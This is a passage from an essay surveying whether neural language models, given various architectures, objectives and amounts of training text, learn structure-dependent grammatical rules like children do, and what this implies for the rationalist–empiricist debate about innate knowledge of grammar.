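Indirect evidence also affected the results. One version of the language used auxiliaries such as *can* and *will*, which are the same for every subject. The other used *do*, *does* and their negatives, as in "The walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks". Here *do* agrees with *walruses*, although *newt* is closer. All six designs chose the main-clause auxiliary more often after training on the second version, even though neither version contained any deciding questions.

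### How much does the design matter?

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, distinguished content-based attention from location-based attention. What the earlier words are affects how much weight each one gets in content-based attention, but not in location-based attention. The table gives the median, across 100 networks, of the share of test questions that began with the main-clause auxiliary.

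| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the basic task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Changing from location-based to content-based attention made SRNs more likely to follow the main-clause rule and GRUs less likely to, a difference that would be hard to predict from a description of the designs. Scores also varied by chance, ranging from 0.17 to 0.90 among SRNs with content-based attention that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

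McCoy and colleagues could partly explain why GRUs with location-based attention scored higher than LSTMs with the same attention. Some of the values in an LSTM's record can grow without limit, which makes it easy for the network to count words and so keep track of their order. The values in a GRU's record stay between −1 and 1. Putting a similar limit on these LSTMs raised their score from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the limit from the GRUs lowered theirs from 0.78 to 0.54.

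A network that forms questions correctly may still have no general preference for rules about nested groups. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, in which the verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. Only networks built around the correct tree structure of each sentence used the structural rule in both tasks. An LSTM designed to form its own trees scored 0.05 on questions. Ordinary recurrent networks did not generalise by structure even when the input marked the groups explicitly. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text.

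### Changing what the network has to predict

Later work found that the same data could lead a network to the main-clause rule without any built-in trees. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), used transformers and varied the training objective. They started every network from scratch because, as Mueller and colleagues had shown in 2022, earlier training on ordinary text can itself give a network a bias towards structure. Among the five objectives were the one McCoy and colleagues had used and ordinary language modelling. The difference between these two is easy to write down:

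Turning statements into questions: raise P(question | statement)

Language modelling: raise P(statement) × P(question | statement)

The extra factor, P(statement), means the network must also predict the words of the statement. After "Your zebras that don't dance", it should give *do* a higher probability than *does*, because *zebras* is plural. A network trained only to repeat the statement can copy the word without having learned agreement. Language modelling therefore turns ordinary statements into evidence about which words form the subject.

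Futrell and Mahowald report that the language-modelling objective led transformers to the main-clause rule, and they compare this with Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. The comparison seems apt, since the context-free grammars that Perfors and colleagues scored also accepted the right questions because of what statements showed about noun phrases.

Futrell and Mahowald describe a similar finding for agreement by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". When tested, the networks preferred *is* to *are* in the second sentence, although agreement with the nearest noun would have fitted the training text equally well.

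These experiments refute the idea that a network needs built-in trees to learn such rules. It may still need some bias, because the data fitted both rules. Language modelling also doesn't always favour structure. In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) trained transformers to predict the words of 348,861 real image captions. In each caption, the subject and the noun nearest the verb were both singular or both plural, as in "A girl with a hat walks". Early in training, the networks tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. They came to favour agreement with the subject only if the training data included some captions that distinguished the two rules, like "Girls with a hat walk". Whether a transformer generalises by structure evidently depends on the rest of the training text as well as on the objective.

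### Removing the evidence from ordinary text

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues brought the test closer to a child's situation by training transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech. They removed the sentences that directly support the correct rule from one version of the text and kept them at roughly their natural frequency in the other. They measured how often a network gave a higher probability to a correct question, such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", than to its incorrect counterpart, "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" Guessing would give 50 per cent.

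The comparison model was a five-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the four words before it. The table gives the percentage of question pairs that each kind of model got right.

| Words of training text | Transformer, deciding sentences removed | Transformer, deciding sentences kept | Five-gram, removed | Five-gram, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
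| 30 million | 54.7 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| 50 million | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 | 50.1 |

The transformers scored significantly above chance, and Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract structural regularities from indirect evidence. This conclusion seems too strong for questions. When the deciding sentences were missing, the five-gram model did better than the transformer at every size, although a five-gram model cannot represent a subject of arbitrary length. Some of the pairs must therefore be solvable from short word sequences, so a score of 55 per cent is not good evidence that a network has acquired the main-clause rule.

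Their evidence is stronger for reflexive pronouns. English speakers accept "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "The boy said the girl likes himself". When the training data contained no direct evidence for this rule, the transformer's score on such pairs still rose from 52.8 per cent at 10 million words to 65.1 per cent at 50 million, while the five-gram model stayed below 50 per cent. Across all the constructions they tested, keeping the sentences that gave direct evidence had no consistent benefit. Researchers have long argued over how often children hear such sentences, but that frequency may not be what matters, at least for these networks.

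*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) applied the same method to the order of words before a noun. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Many other languages also put the adjective closest to the noun and words like *these* furthest away, with numerals in between. In a sample of 576 languages, 472 follow orders consistent with this. When people learn an artificial language from phrases with a single modifier, they tend to follow the same pattern when combining two.

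Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld took 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia and replaced every phrase that combined such modifiers. "These two dogs", for instance, would become "these dogs" in one sentence and "two dogs" in another. They trained transformers of three sizes, five of each, and tested them on 150 pairs of orders. The smallest networks preferred the usual order in 76.0 per cent of the pairs, the medium ones in 73.3 per cent and the largest in 70.0 per cent.

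The networks' preferences differ somewhat from people's. The networks were most consistent about putting *these* before a numeral (94 per cent for the smallest networks) and least consistent about putting it before an adjective, where people's preference is usually strongest. The text still contained many phrases like "the two dogs", because Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not count *the* as a modifier. A network that treats *these* like *the* could get useful indirect evidence from such phrases.

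### Can networks learn languages that nobody speaks?

A network that learns English well may have a bias that suits human languages, or it may be able to learn almost anything. Researchers try to find out which by training networks on languages that linguists consider impossible for people. In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull asserted that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They linked to a 2020 study of recurrent networks by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers.

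In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on transformers. They altered English text in various ways and trained several models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on each version, so that they could estimate how much the results varied by chance. The short sentences below illustrate such alterations.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
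| None | The man who is tall is happy |
| Random order, different every time | tall the happy is who man is |
| Fixed order for all sentences of the same length | is the is man happy tall who |
| Part of the sentence reversed | The man who happy is tall is |
| Verb ending replaced by a marker four words later | The man walk to the old shop S today |

They compared learning curves, which plot a model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) during training. According to Futrell and Mahowald's summary, the models consistently learned English faster than any altered version.

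Such comparisons are only fair if a perfect learner would do equally well on both languages. This holds for a fixed reordering because anyone who knows the rule can undo it. Each altered sentence is exactly as probable as the original, so any difference in learning comes from the learner. Random shuffling, however, can add up to 22 bits of unavoidable uncertainty to a ten-word sentence, because ten different words have 10! (about 3.6 million) orders. That is 2.2 bits per word, enough to make even a perfect learner's perplexity about 4.5 times as high. We therefore can't infer anything about a model's bias from its poor score on randomly shuffled English.

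In 2025 Yang, Aoyama, Yao and Wilcox extended the experiments to languages other than English. Shuffled languages were again difficult, but several other impossible languages were easy. The models' preference for real languages appears weaker than people's.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that these experiments support Chomsky. In their reading, Kallini and colleagues found only two kinds of language clearly harder than English, and neither result is surprising. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, and a different fixed order for every sentence length amounts to many separate languages. The models learned several of the other altered versions almost as easily as English, including one that Mitchell and Bowers devised. Bowers and Mitchell also cite a 2025 study by Ziv and colleagues in which models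 had no trouble with partly reversed sentences, and a 2024 study in which models did as well on scientific text written backwards as on normal scientific text.

They also argue from the no-free-lunch theorems that every learner must do badly on some languages, so a model's failure to learn a particular impossible language is no evidence that it resembles a person. They say that its success in learning another impossible language shows that it does not resemble one.

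Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 study with Kallini, replied in April 2026 that *all* the altered versions had been harder to learn than English. Some may still have been only slightly harder, which is roughly what Bowers and Mitchell mean by "almost as easily". The two sides disagree more about how large a difference should count than about the results.

Bowers and Mitchell's explanation that the difficult languages are more complex depends on how complexity is measured. A table that assigns an arbitrary word order to each sentence length up to 30 words takes about 1,400 bits. For a learner that minimises description length, the description of shuffled English would be only that much longer than the description of English, which is negligible next to millions of words of text. If shuffled English is much harder for transformers to learn than this small difference implies, their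 bias is not just a preference for short descriptions.

Reversed English is also a doubtful example of an impossible language. Its grammar can use the same nested groups as English grammar, with the parts of each group in the opposite order, so "the man" becomes "man the". A learner strongly biased towards nested groups could still learn it easily. The evidence on how well transformers learn it is also mixed. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that a GPT-2 model's final error was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed English as on normal English, while LSTMs did about equally well on both. But they trained only one model per condition, and the 2018 and 2020 experiments with questions showed how much two networks of the same design can differ.

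### Can people learn them?

Bowers and Mitchell's argument requires that people cannot learn impossible languages, or at least not as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply that there is little evidence for this. In an experiment by Musso and colleagues, German speakers studying Italian and Japanese learned invented, "impossible" rules about as well as real ones. One invented rule put the negation after the third meaningful unit of the sentence. Brain scans showed activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area associated with grammar, for the real rules but not for the invented ones. This fits the idea that the participants solved the invented rules like a puzzle, but Futrell and Mahowald point out that the difference may just reflect a lack of practice with such patterns.

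Smith and colleagues (1993) had earlier studied four linguistics students and a man with an exceptional talent for languages. The man apparently learned an impossible word order and an impossible agreement pattern, but not a rule that placed an emphatic marker by counting words. The published results are not systematic, and it is hard to generalise from one unusual person.

Neither experiment involved children, the learners Chomsky's theory is about. Jennifer Culbertson and Elissa Newport have found that when children learn small artificial languages that violate common patterns, they often change the languages to restore those patterns. This is evidence that children strongly prefer the common patterns, but not that they can't learn others. Until someone knows how children would cope with the languages in these experiments, a model's success in learning one of those languages cannot falsify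 the model as a model of children. But learning English better than shuffled English is a low standard that a learner could meet with a bias very different from a child's.

### Information locality and low sensitivity

Futrell and Mahowald think it is more useful to ask what the models' successes and failures reveal about their biases. They propose two biases that transformers and human languages may share.

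*Information locality* is the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together. English speakers say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box". Many boxes are brown, while almost anything can be big, so *brown* and *box* predict each other better than *big* and *box* do. A standard measure of this is *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose *brown* accounts for 1 in 1,000 adjectives overall but 1 in 50 of those that describe boxes. It is 20 times as common with *box* as it is overall, so its PMI with *box* is about 4.3 bits. If *big* is only twice as common with *box* as it is overall, its PMI is 1 bit. Information locality therefore puts *brown* next to the noun, because it has the higher PMI.

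Futrell and Mahowald attribute the corresponding bias in language models to their training on predicting the next word. This bias would explain much of the pattern that Bowers and Mitchell describe. Shuffling a sentence separates words that predict each other, whereas reversing it leaves every word next to the same neighbours. A learner that relies on nearby words should therefore learn reversed languages fairly easily but have difficulty with shuffled ones.

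Information locality does not explain everything. In Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's training text, the average PMI with the noun was highest for adjectives and lowest for words like *these*, as the usual order would require. But PMI correctly predicted which order their networks would prefer in only 52 to 54 per cent of test pairs. Information locality also does nothing to favour the main-clause rule. In "Is the man who is tall happy?", five words separate the first *is* from *happy*, the word it belongs with. In the incorrect "Is the man who tall is happy?", only three words separate the first *is* from *tall*.

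The other proposed bias is towards rules with *low sensitivity*. A rule is sensitive if small changes to its input often change its output. For example, if one symbol in the string 1011 is flipped, the output of the rule "accept strings that begin with 1" changes only if that symbol is the first. The output of the rule "accept strings with an odd number of 1s" changes whichever symbol is flipped, so this rule is as sensitive as a rule can be.

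A transformer can represent the odd-number rule, but only with precisely adjusted weights. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that slightly changing those weights gives the network a different, less sensitive rule. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to reach the odd-number rule and stay there.

Human languages also seem to avoid such rules. No known language accepts a word only if it contains an odd number of some sound. Repeated negation is an exception, since each *not* in "They are not not not wearing a tie" reverses the meaning, but people rarely talk like this and have trouble understanding it.

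Low sensitivity is a different kind of simplicity from the one symbolic learners use. Horning's learner needed only ten strings to favour a grammar that allowed an even number of *a*s, because that grammar is short. A transformer should have difficulty learning the same language, even though its grammar is short.

Wang and Ma's experiments included a language that placed a negation according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. Their GPT-2 model did clearly worse on this language than on English when the training text was small and simple, but hardly any worse when it was larger and more natural. This does not directly test low sensitivity, because the rule is sensitive only to added or missing words, and not to exchanging one word for another.

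### How much text do children and models need?

The models in everyday use learn from far more text than any child does. Kuribayashi and Baldwin give an estimate that GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 2,000 times as much as a ten-year-old has heard. Large models now train on about 30 trillion words. If a person hears about 100 million words while growing up, these models get 300,000 times as many. With enough data, even the rare constructions are no longer a problem. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on nine types of sentence, including the questions, and it got more than 90 per cent of the pairs right for each type.

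Models trained on about as many words as a child hears, at most about 60 million by the age of five, do much worse. The table compares the scores of Yang and colleagues' transformers with children's results from earlier studies. The scores for 10 and 50 million words are from transformers trained without direct evidence.

| Construction | Younger children | Older children | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words |
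|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Reflexives | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the models chose between two sentences while the children had to produce sentences or act them out. A score of 38 per cent therefore does not mean that the children did worse than chance. The trends are more informative. Children improve greatly within about two years on both constructions. The transformers improve steadily on reflexives but not at all on questions, where their score at 100 million words is no longer significantly above chance. LSTMs got worse on questions with more text, falling to 45.1 per cent at 100 million words. The original GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger of these transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of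 text, scored 78.7 per cent.

The results also depend on how strict the test is. Yang and colleagues tested transformers on *islands*, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. For example, English speakers don't ask "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" After training on 50 million words, the transformers scored 72.2 per cent. But with a stricter test, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words had not acquired two of the three kinds of island that Yang and colleagues examined.

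A better bias might allow a model to learn from less text. Yang and colleagues tried three on transformers with 10 million words:

- They first trained the network on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner, to give it a weak bias towards nested structure.
- They trained the network's attention to follow the links between words in a grammatical analysis of each sentence, which is a much stronger bias.
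- They made it harder at first for the network to use distant words, to imitate a young child's limited memory. On pass *t* through the text, they subtracted 0.6^t × *d* from the attention score of a word *d* places back, so the penalty had almost vanished by the tenth pass.

On broad tests of grammar, the grammatical analysis helped most, followed by the limited memory. On the constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The grammatical analysis helped with questions and reflexives, and the brackets combined with limited memory helped with islands, but no change helped with all the constructions. Futrell and Mahowald report similar results from earlier attempts to build linguistic structure into networks, which made learning somewhat more efficient but not nearly as efficient as a child's. McCoy and Griffiths's meta-learned starting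 weights also made little difference on their full corpus of speech to children.

The problem may be the networks' data rather than the networks themselves, because children can also see what people are talking about. A picture of a cat walking with glasses on shows that the cat is walking and the glasses are not, which could help a learner work out that *walks* agrees with *cat*. Kuribayashi and Baldwin gave their networks the photographs that went with the captions, but this made no substantial difference to which agreement rule the networks learned. Images did help when the captions described simple coloured shapes and the pictures contained nothing else, especially early in training. Real scenes contain many things that a sentence does not mention, and children can follow a speaker's gaze or see where someone is pointing to help them pick out the relevant ones.

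## Does the need for a bias decide between rationalism and empiricism?

Empiricists hold that knowledge comes mainly from sensory experience. Rationalists think the mind itself supplies much of it, and in debates about language they usually mean that children have innate knowledge of grammar. When neural networks learned to write fluent English from text alone, some philosophers and psychologists took this as support for empiricism. Others replied that the networks succeed only because of what engineers built into them. The reply amounts to a short argument:

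1. Language models need built-in structure in order to learn.
2. Empiricists deny that learners have built-in structure.
3. So the success of language models does not support empiricism.

No learner can generalise without an inductive bias, so the first premise is true if a bias counts as built-in structure. The second premise is much more doubtful.

### Did Quine retreat?

Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2021) make a version of this argument in their history of empiricism, *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*. They discuss the behaviourists of the 1950s, the small neural networks of the 1980s, and recent deep networks, mainly the convolutional networks that recognise images. Each time, they say, researchers set out to explain learning from data alone, ran into difficulties and added structure to overcome them. Childers and colleagues do not object to the additions, but think each one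 makes the original empiricist position less credible.

Childers and colleagues take Quine as their first example. Quine had answered Chomsky's complaint about the probability of sentences by saying that what matters is how likely a speaker is to respond in particular circumstances. They object that a child would need immense amounts of data to learn such probabilities by counting, and so must have some further apparatus. In 1969 Quine wrote that his kind of empiricist could accept an "innate readiness for language learning", which they read as a concession to Chomsky that significantly weakened Quine's empiricism. They apply the same standard to neural networks, whose designers choose the number of layers and the density of connections before training starts. They argue that the more a designer has to fix in advance, the less the system deserves to be called empiricist.

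King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, calls this reading of the dispute "extremely idiosyncratic". Even Hume needed innate principles to explain how people combine simple ideas into complex thoughts. Quine called his own position externalised empiricism because he studied people's observable use of language instead of looking inward at ideas. He accepted innate mechanisms as long as experiments could establish them, and wrote that the behaviourist was "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck" in them.

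The dates support King. Quine had already credited children with a quality space in *Word and Object*, eight years before Chomsky published his criticism of the book, so he can't have added the quality space in response. King also notes that the behaviourists John Watson, in 1924, and B. F. Skinner, in 1953, similarly acknowledged innate structure. Childers and colleagues make a stronger objection, that Quine never explained what the readiness for language consists of. Until someone does, it could turn out to be very like what Chomsky proposed.

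Chomsky rejected the second premise. In a 1975 passage that King quotes, he wrote of innate structure that "No rational person denies this, nor has the question been at issue." For him, the crucial question was what kind of structure it is, whether a passive system that processes data bit by bit and forms habits or an active one that is the source of a person's linguistic competence.

The premise would also make empiricism too easy to refute. If empiricists had to deny all built-in structure, Mitchell's argument about bias would settle the debate without any study of language models or children. *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (Buckner, 2023) cites Laurence and Margolis's worry that if the debate is about whether the mind has any innate structure at all, "there aren't really any empiricists".

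But King's defence makes empiricism too hard to refute. An externalised empiricist who accepts whatever innate mechanisms experiments reveal would have to accept an innate universal grammar if experiments revealed one. Externalised empiricism is then a view about what counts as evidence, and no discovery about children or language models could count against it. King does not seem to mind, since he thinks the distinction between rationalism and empiricism is becoming less useful. But anyone who wants to know whether children have innate knowledge of grammar still needs a definition of empiricism that would allow empiricists to be wrong.

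### What is left to disagree about?

Stich (1978), in *Empiricism, Innateness, and Linguistic Universals*, defines empiricism by the learning mechanisms that empiricists propose, which are typically simple, impose little structure on what the learner ends up with, and are not specific to one species or one task. Simplicity and structure are matters of degree, so two people can both accept innate mechanisms and still disagree about how much is innate.

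Buckner defends a moderate view called *origin empiricism*. Locke compared the newborn mind to a blank slate only because he thought it had no ideas yet, and he also thought it had innate faculties, such as memory, for working on ideas once it acquired them. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of "cheating" by relying on an innate faculty of imagination. Buckner answers that Hume claimed only that our simple ideas come from experience, so Hume could consistently hold that imagination is innate.

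The psychologist Gary Marcus has expressed the disagreement as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for algorithms, r for the formats in which the mind represents things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. According to Marcus, an empiricist like Locke would set r and k to zero and a to almost nothing. Buckner thinks no serious empiricist has to set all three so low. In Marcus's terms, origin empiricism seems to require only that k be close to zero.

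Buckner suggests judging how domain-specific an innate mechanism is by the range of inputs it responds to. At one extreme is a mechanism that makes an animal dart out its tongue and is triggered only by flies, and at the other is a memory that can store any experience. Chomsky's proposals have moved a long way toward the general end. At their most elaborate, they included potentially hundreds of innate principles and parameters. Since the 1990s he has tried to reduce these to perhaps a single operation, Merge, which joins structures into larger ones. According to Buckner, Chomsky now seems to accept that Merge might be useful outside language too. If it is, the need for Merge is no longer evidence for a bias specific to language.

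The innate contribution may also be a hard limit or a soft preference, which is a separate question from whether it is specific to language. Childers and colleagues note that Buckner, in earlier work on convolutional networks, accepted "infinitely-strong, domain-general priors", and they ask how a system with such priors could be empiricist. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere in an image, so it can't learn to look for edges only in the top left corner. That is a hard limit, but it helps with faces, cars and handwriting alike. Conversely, a child's initial guess that sentences must have subjects would be a soft preference that serves only language. A defender of general-purpose learning can therefore accept some very strong constraints.

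In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" that generative linguists have made, because engineers built in none of the principles those linguists considered necessary. But he doesn't think the models are blank slates. Chomsky had compared them to a theory of physics in which "Anything goes". Piantadosi replies that networks that can in principle represent the same functions still differ greatly in how well they learn language, so researchers can find out which built-in assumptions help.

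The linguist Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi that the models' biases are too unlike children's. For example, English speakers say "the book that Ann bought and that Bill reviewed", but not "the book that Ann bought and that Bill reviewed the film", because if one of two joined relative clauses has a gap where "the book" would go, the other needs one too. Children learn this, but Katzir and his colleagues found that four language models of the time did not. He also notes that no known language seems to have a word like "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers, even though the verb "outnumber" expresses that meaning. Katzir thinks the absence of such words reflects innate biases that language models lack.

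| | What a learner of language needs | What language models show |
|---|---|---|
| Piantadosi | A suitable general architecture, with no innate principles of grammar | Strong claims for innate grammar are wrong |
| Buckner | General faculties such as memory, with few or no innate concepts | Moderate empiricism is more plausible than it was |
| Futrell and Mahowald | Mostly soft, domain-general preferences | A flexible learner can acquire grammar without hard linguistic limits |
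| Millière | Substantial biases, which may be domain-general | Grammar is learnable in principle, but the evidence about children is tentative |
| Katzir | Biases and representations like those linguists propose | Very little about people, because models generalise differently |

Everyone in the table accepts that learners have biases. Millière adds that many supporters of universal grammar also give statistical learning an important role, with innate knowledge directing the child's attention to the right statistics. He finds it natural for moderates on both sides to "meet somewhere in the middle". They would still disagree about whether anything innate is specific to language.

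### Would refuting empiricism establish universal grammar?

Stich finds one argument most persuasive for the claim that his simple, general mechanisms cannot learn English. Imagine a rational scientist who has all the data a child has but doesn't know what human languages have in common. Many grammars fit the data, and the right one need not be the simplest, so the scientist could not be reasonably sure of having found it. The scientist can make every inference that an empiricist learning mechanism can, so if the scientist fails, the argument goes, the mechanism must fail too.

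This sets the standard too high, because a child doesn't have to justify its choice of grammar as a scientist does. A simple mechanism with a slight preference for nested groups might settle on the main-clause rule at once, while a careful scientist would still be waiting for evidence. Stich himself points out that a learning mechanism need not follow the rules of inductive reasoning, though he does so against a different argument of Chomsky's.

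Chomsky often argued that if children could not have learned some feature of their grammar from the evidence, it must be universal, meaning that every language humans could learn has it. Stich replies that this does not follow. He imagines a child with an innate system that can produce 17 very different categories of grammar. Only the thirteenth has the feature, and the child searches that category only if the local word for a certain shade of red has more than one syllable. With this enormous innate endowment, the child acquires the feature without evidence for it, but children elsewhere learn languages that lack it. This deliberately outlandish example shows that even a strong, language-specific bias need not give all human languages anything interesting in common.

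Stich also doubts the reverse inference, from what languages share to what is innate. He takes up the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that languages may resemble one another because they descend from a single ancestor. This could in principle explain why no language has "gleeb". But if common descent were the only reason, every known language would have had to keep excluding such words while vocabulary and word order changed almost beyond recognition. It seems more likely that something about people keeps words like "gleeb" out, although it could be a general fact about how people think or communicate.

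### What can a model show about children?

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) distinguish two claims about learnability that are easily confused. The first is that no amount of exposure to sentences would be enough for a learner without innate knowledge of grammar. The second, which they call the developmental claim, is that the sentences children hear are not enough for such a learner. Language models are strong evidence against the first claim, because they learned a great deal of grammar without innate knowledge of it. They do not directly contradict the second, because most of them were trained on vastly more words than any child hears.

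King thinks that even this gives the models too much importance. In his view, how the models learn is relevant to people only if people learn in the same way, and he describes two differences that suggest they don't. Children need far less data, and they connect their first words to things that they and the people around them can perceive, whereas the models learn from text. He borrows Kodner and colleagues' example of a digital watch and a mechanical one, which both keep good time but work differently.

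The watches show why similar results are poor evidence of a similar mechanism. But a single digital watch would refute the claim that nothing without springs could keep time, however little it resembled a mechanical one. King allows that language models would be relevant to a claim about every possible kind of mind, but says people have not conducted the debate that way. Some have, since Millière and Buckner cite a 2021 linguistics textbook that still defends the claim that no amount of data would be enough.

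The developmental claim is harder to test, and King's two differences affect it in opposite ways. Extra text is an advantage for the model, so we can infer little from its success about what a child could do. Having no senses is a handicap, and Millière argues that if a model learns something despite a handicap, people should be able to learn it without the handicap. That is reasonable if the model has no compensating advantages, but it usually has some. Its text comes already divided into words or parts of words, and it may go through the same text many times, while a child normally hears an utterance once.

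Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the models may be less cut off from the world than King suggests. They imagine a student who wrongly writes that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem. The student never met Peano, but still refers to him, because other people's use of the name leads back to him. The same could be true of a model that learned the name from people's writing. King replies that this leaves out a more basic step, because infants first connect words with what is going on around them, as in Quine's account, and only later learn to refer to objects. Children and models do differ in this way, but the difference matters less for grammar, since a learner might work out which auxiliary to move without knowing what any of the words refer to.

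If a network with no language-specific bias learned to form questions correctly from the kind and amount of speech a child hears, that would refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this construction. The argument's conclusion could still be true, because children may have innate knowledge of grammar even if they could have learned to form questions without it.

We can conclude less when a network fails to learn a rule from a child's data, because another general-purpose network might succeed. Piantadosi therefore treats current models as a lower bound on what is possible, and predicts that small changes to their architecture will let them learn from much less data. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the four models' failure with relative clauses that children's biases must be linguistic. But it doesn't support his further claim that the models are serious theories of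 human language. Katzir says that to count as such a theory, a model must make the same distinctions as people after learning from the same amount of data. He adds that a later model's success with even more text would change nothing, which is true if the question is how children learn.

Katzir considers this requirement weak, because a model could meet it and still work quite differently from a child. More detailed comparisons cover the order in which learners acquire structures and the mistakes they make on the way. Millière describes a 2023 study by Linnea Evanson and colleagues, in which 48 networks mastered simple sentences, *wh*-questions and relative clauses in the same order as children. But three structures can come in only six orders, and almost any learner would find simple sentences easiest, so the match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

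Even excellent performance can come from cues that people don't use. Childers and colleagues describe a 2019 image-recognition experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. The researchers took pictures from one category, such as animals, and added features of another, such as planes, that people could not see. They labelled the altered pictures as planes and trained a new network on them. The training pictures looked to people like mislabelled animals, but the network could then recognise ordinary pictures of planes. A network that answers correctly about sentences may also rely on something other than the rule people follow, as the five-gram model did in the tests on English questions.

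## When does a learner implement a theory of induction?

A learner can draw the conclusions that a theory of induction recommends without doing anything the theory describes, just as a network can judge sentences correctly without following the rule that people follow. So when someone claims that a child or a network follows a theory of induction, the claim could mean any of four things:

- The learner *fits* the theory: its conclusions agree with the theory.
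- The learner *implements* the theory: its internal workings carry the theory out.
- The learner *represents* the theory and could state it.
- The theory is *correct*, so learners ought to follow it.

Implementing a theory of induction is different from being able to state it and from making good predictions. A statistics student may be able to state Bayes' rule but ignore it when betting, and a machine can implement a theory faithfully and still make terrible predictions.

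### Fitting and guiding

In 1970 Quine imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that they were *extensionally equivalent*, meaning that they generate exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule fits any behaviour it correctly describes, but it guides a person only if it causes their behaviour and they can state it.

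Both grammars fit native speakers of English too, but neither guides them, since hardly any native speaker could state the rules. Chomsky held that native speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state it. Quine called this a "midpoint" between fitting and guiding, and asked what evidence could support it. For example, one grammar might divide the sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Quine argued that asking native speakers which division is right does not help, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves.

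Quine's notion of guiding combines causing behaviour with being statable. If we drop the second requirement, we get implementation, which is roughly Chomsky's midpoint.

Chomsky had already answered a similar worry about translation by noting that physicists also choose between theories that fit all their data. He later compared linguists to astronomers who work out what happens inside the sun from the light at its surface. The comparison is fair, because two theories can predict the same light and still disagree about the sun's interior. The Danish schools differ in the same way. If a teacher changed one rule in each grammar, boys from the two schools might no longer produce the same sentences, because the grammars had used different rules to produce them. But the comparison with physics only shows that there can be a fact about which rules speakers follow, and doesn't supply the evidence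 Quine asked for.

### Why a learner cannot state all its rules

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a Tortoise accepts two premises:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever. The Tortoise lacks the habit of moving from premises to a conclusion, which another premise would not supply.

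Suppose a learner has stored the sentence "Prefer the shorter of two grammars that fit equally well". The sentence makes no difference unless something compares the grammars and discards the longer one. If the learner needs a second stored sentence to do this, it will need a third to use the second, and so on. A computer avoids this regress because its processor carries out instructions without first looking up how.

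Every learner must therefore have some way of drawing conclusions that isn't itself one of its stated premises. Carroll's argument doesn't establish what that way is, or whether it has anything to do with grammar. Quine used the argument in 1936 against the view that logic rests entirely on explicit conventions. He also worried that appealing to unstated conventions might explain nothing, and the same worry applies to unstated theories of induction.

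### Two machines that predict alike

Imagine two machines that predict the tosses of a bent coin. The counting machine stores only the number of tosses, n, and the number of heads, h. It calculates

P(next toss is heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

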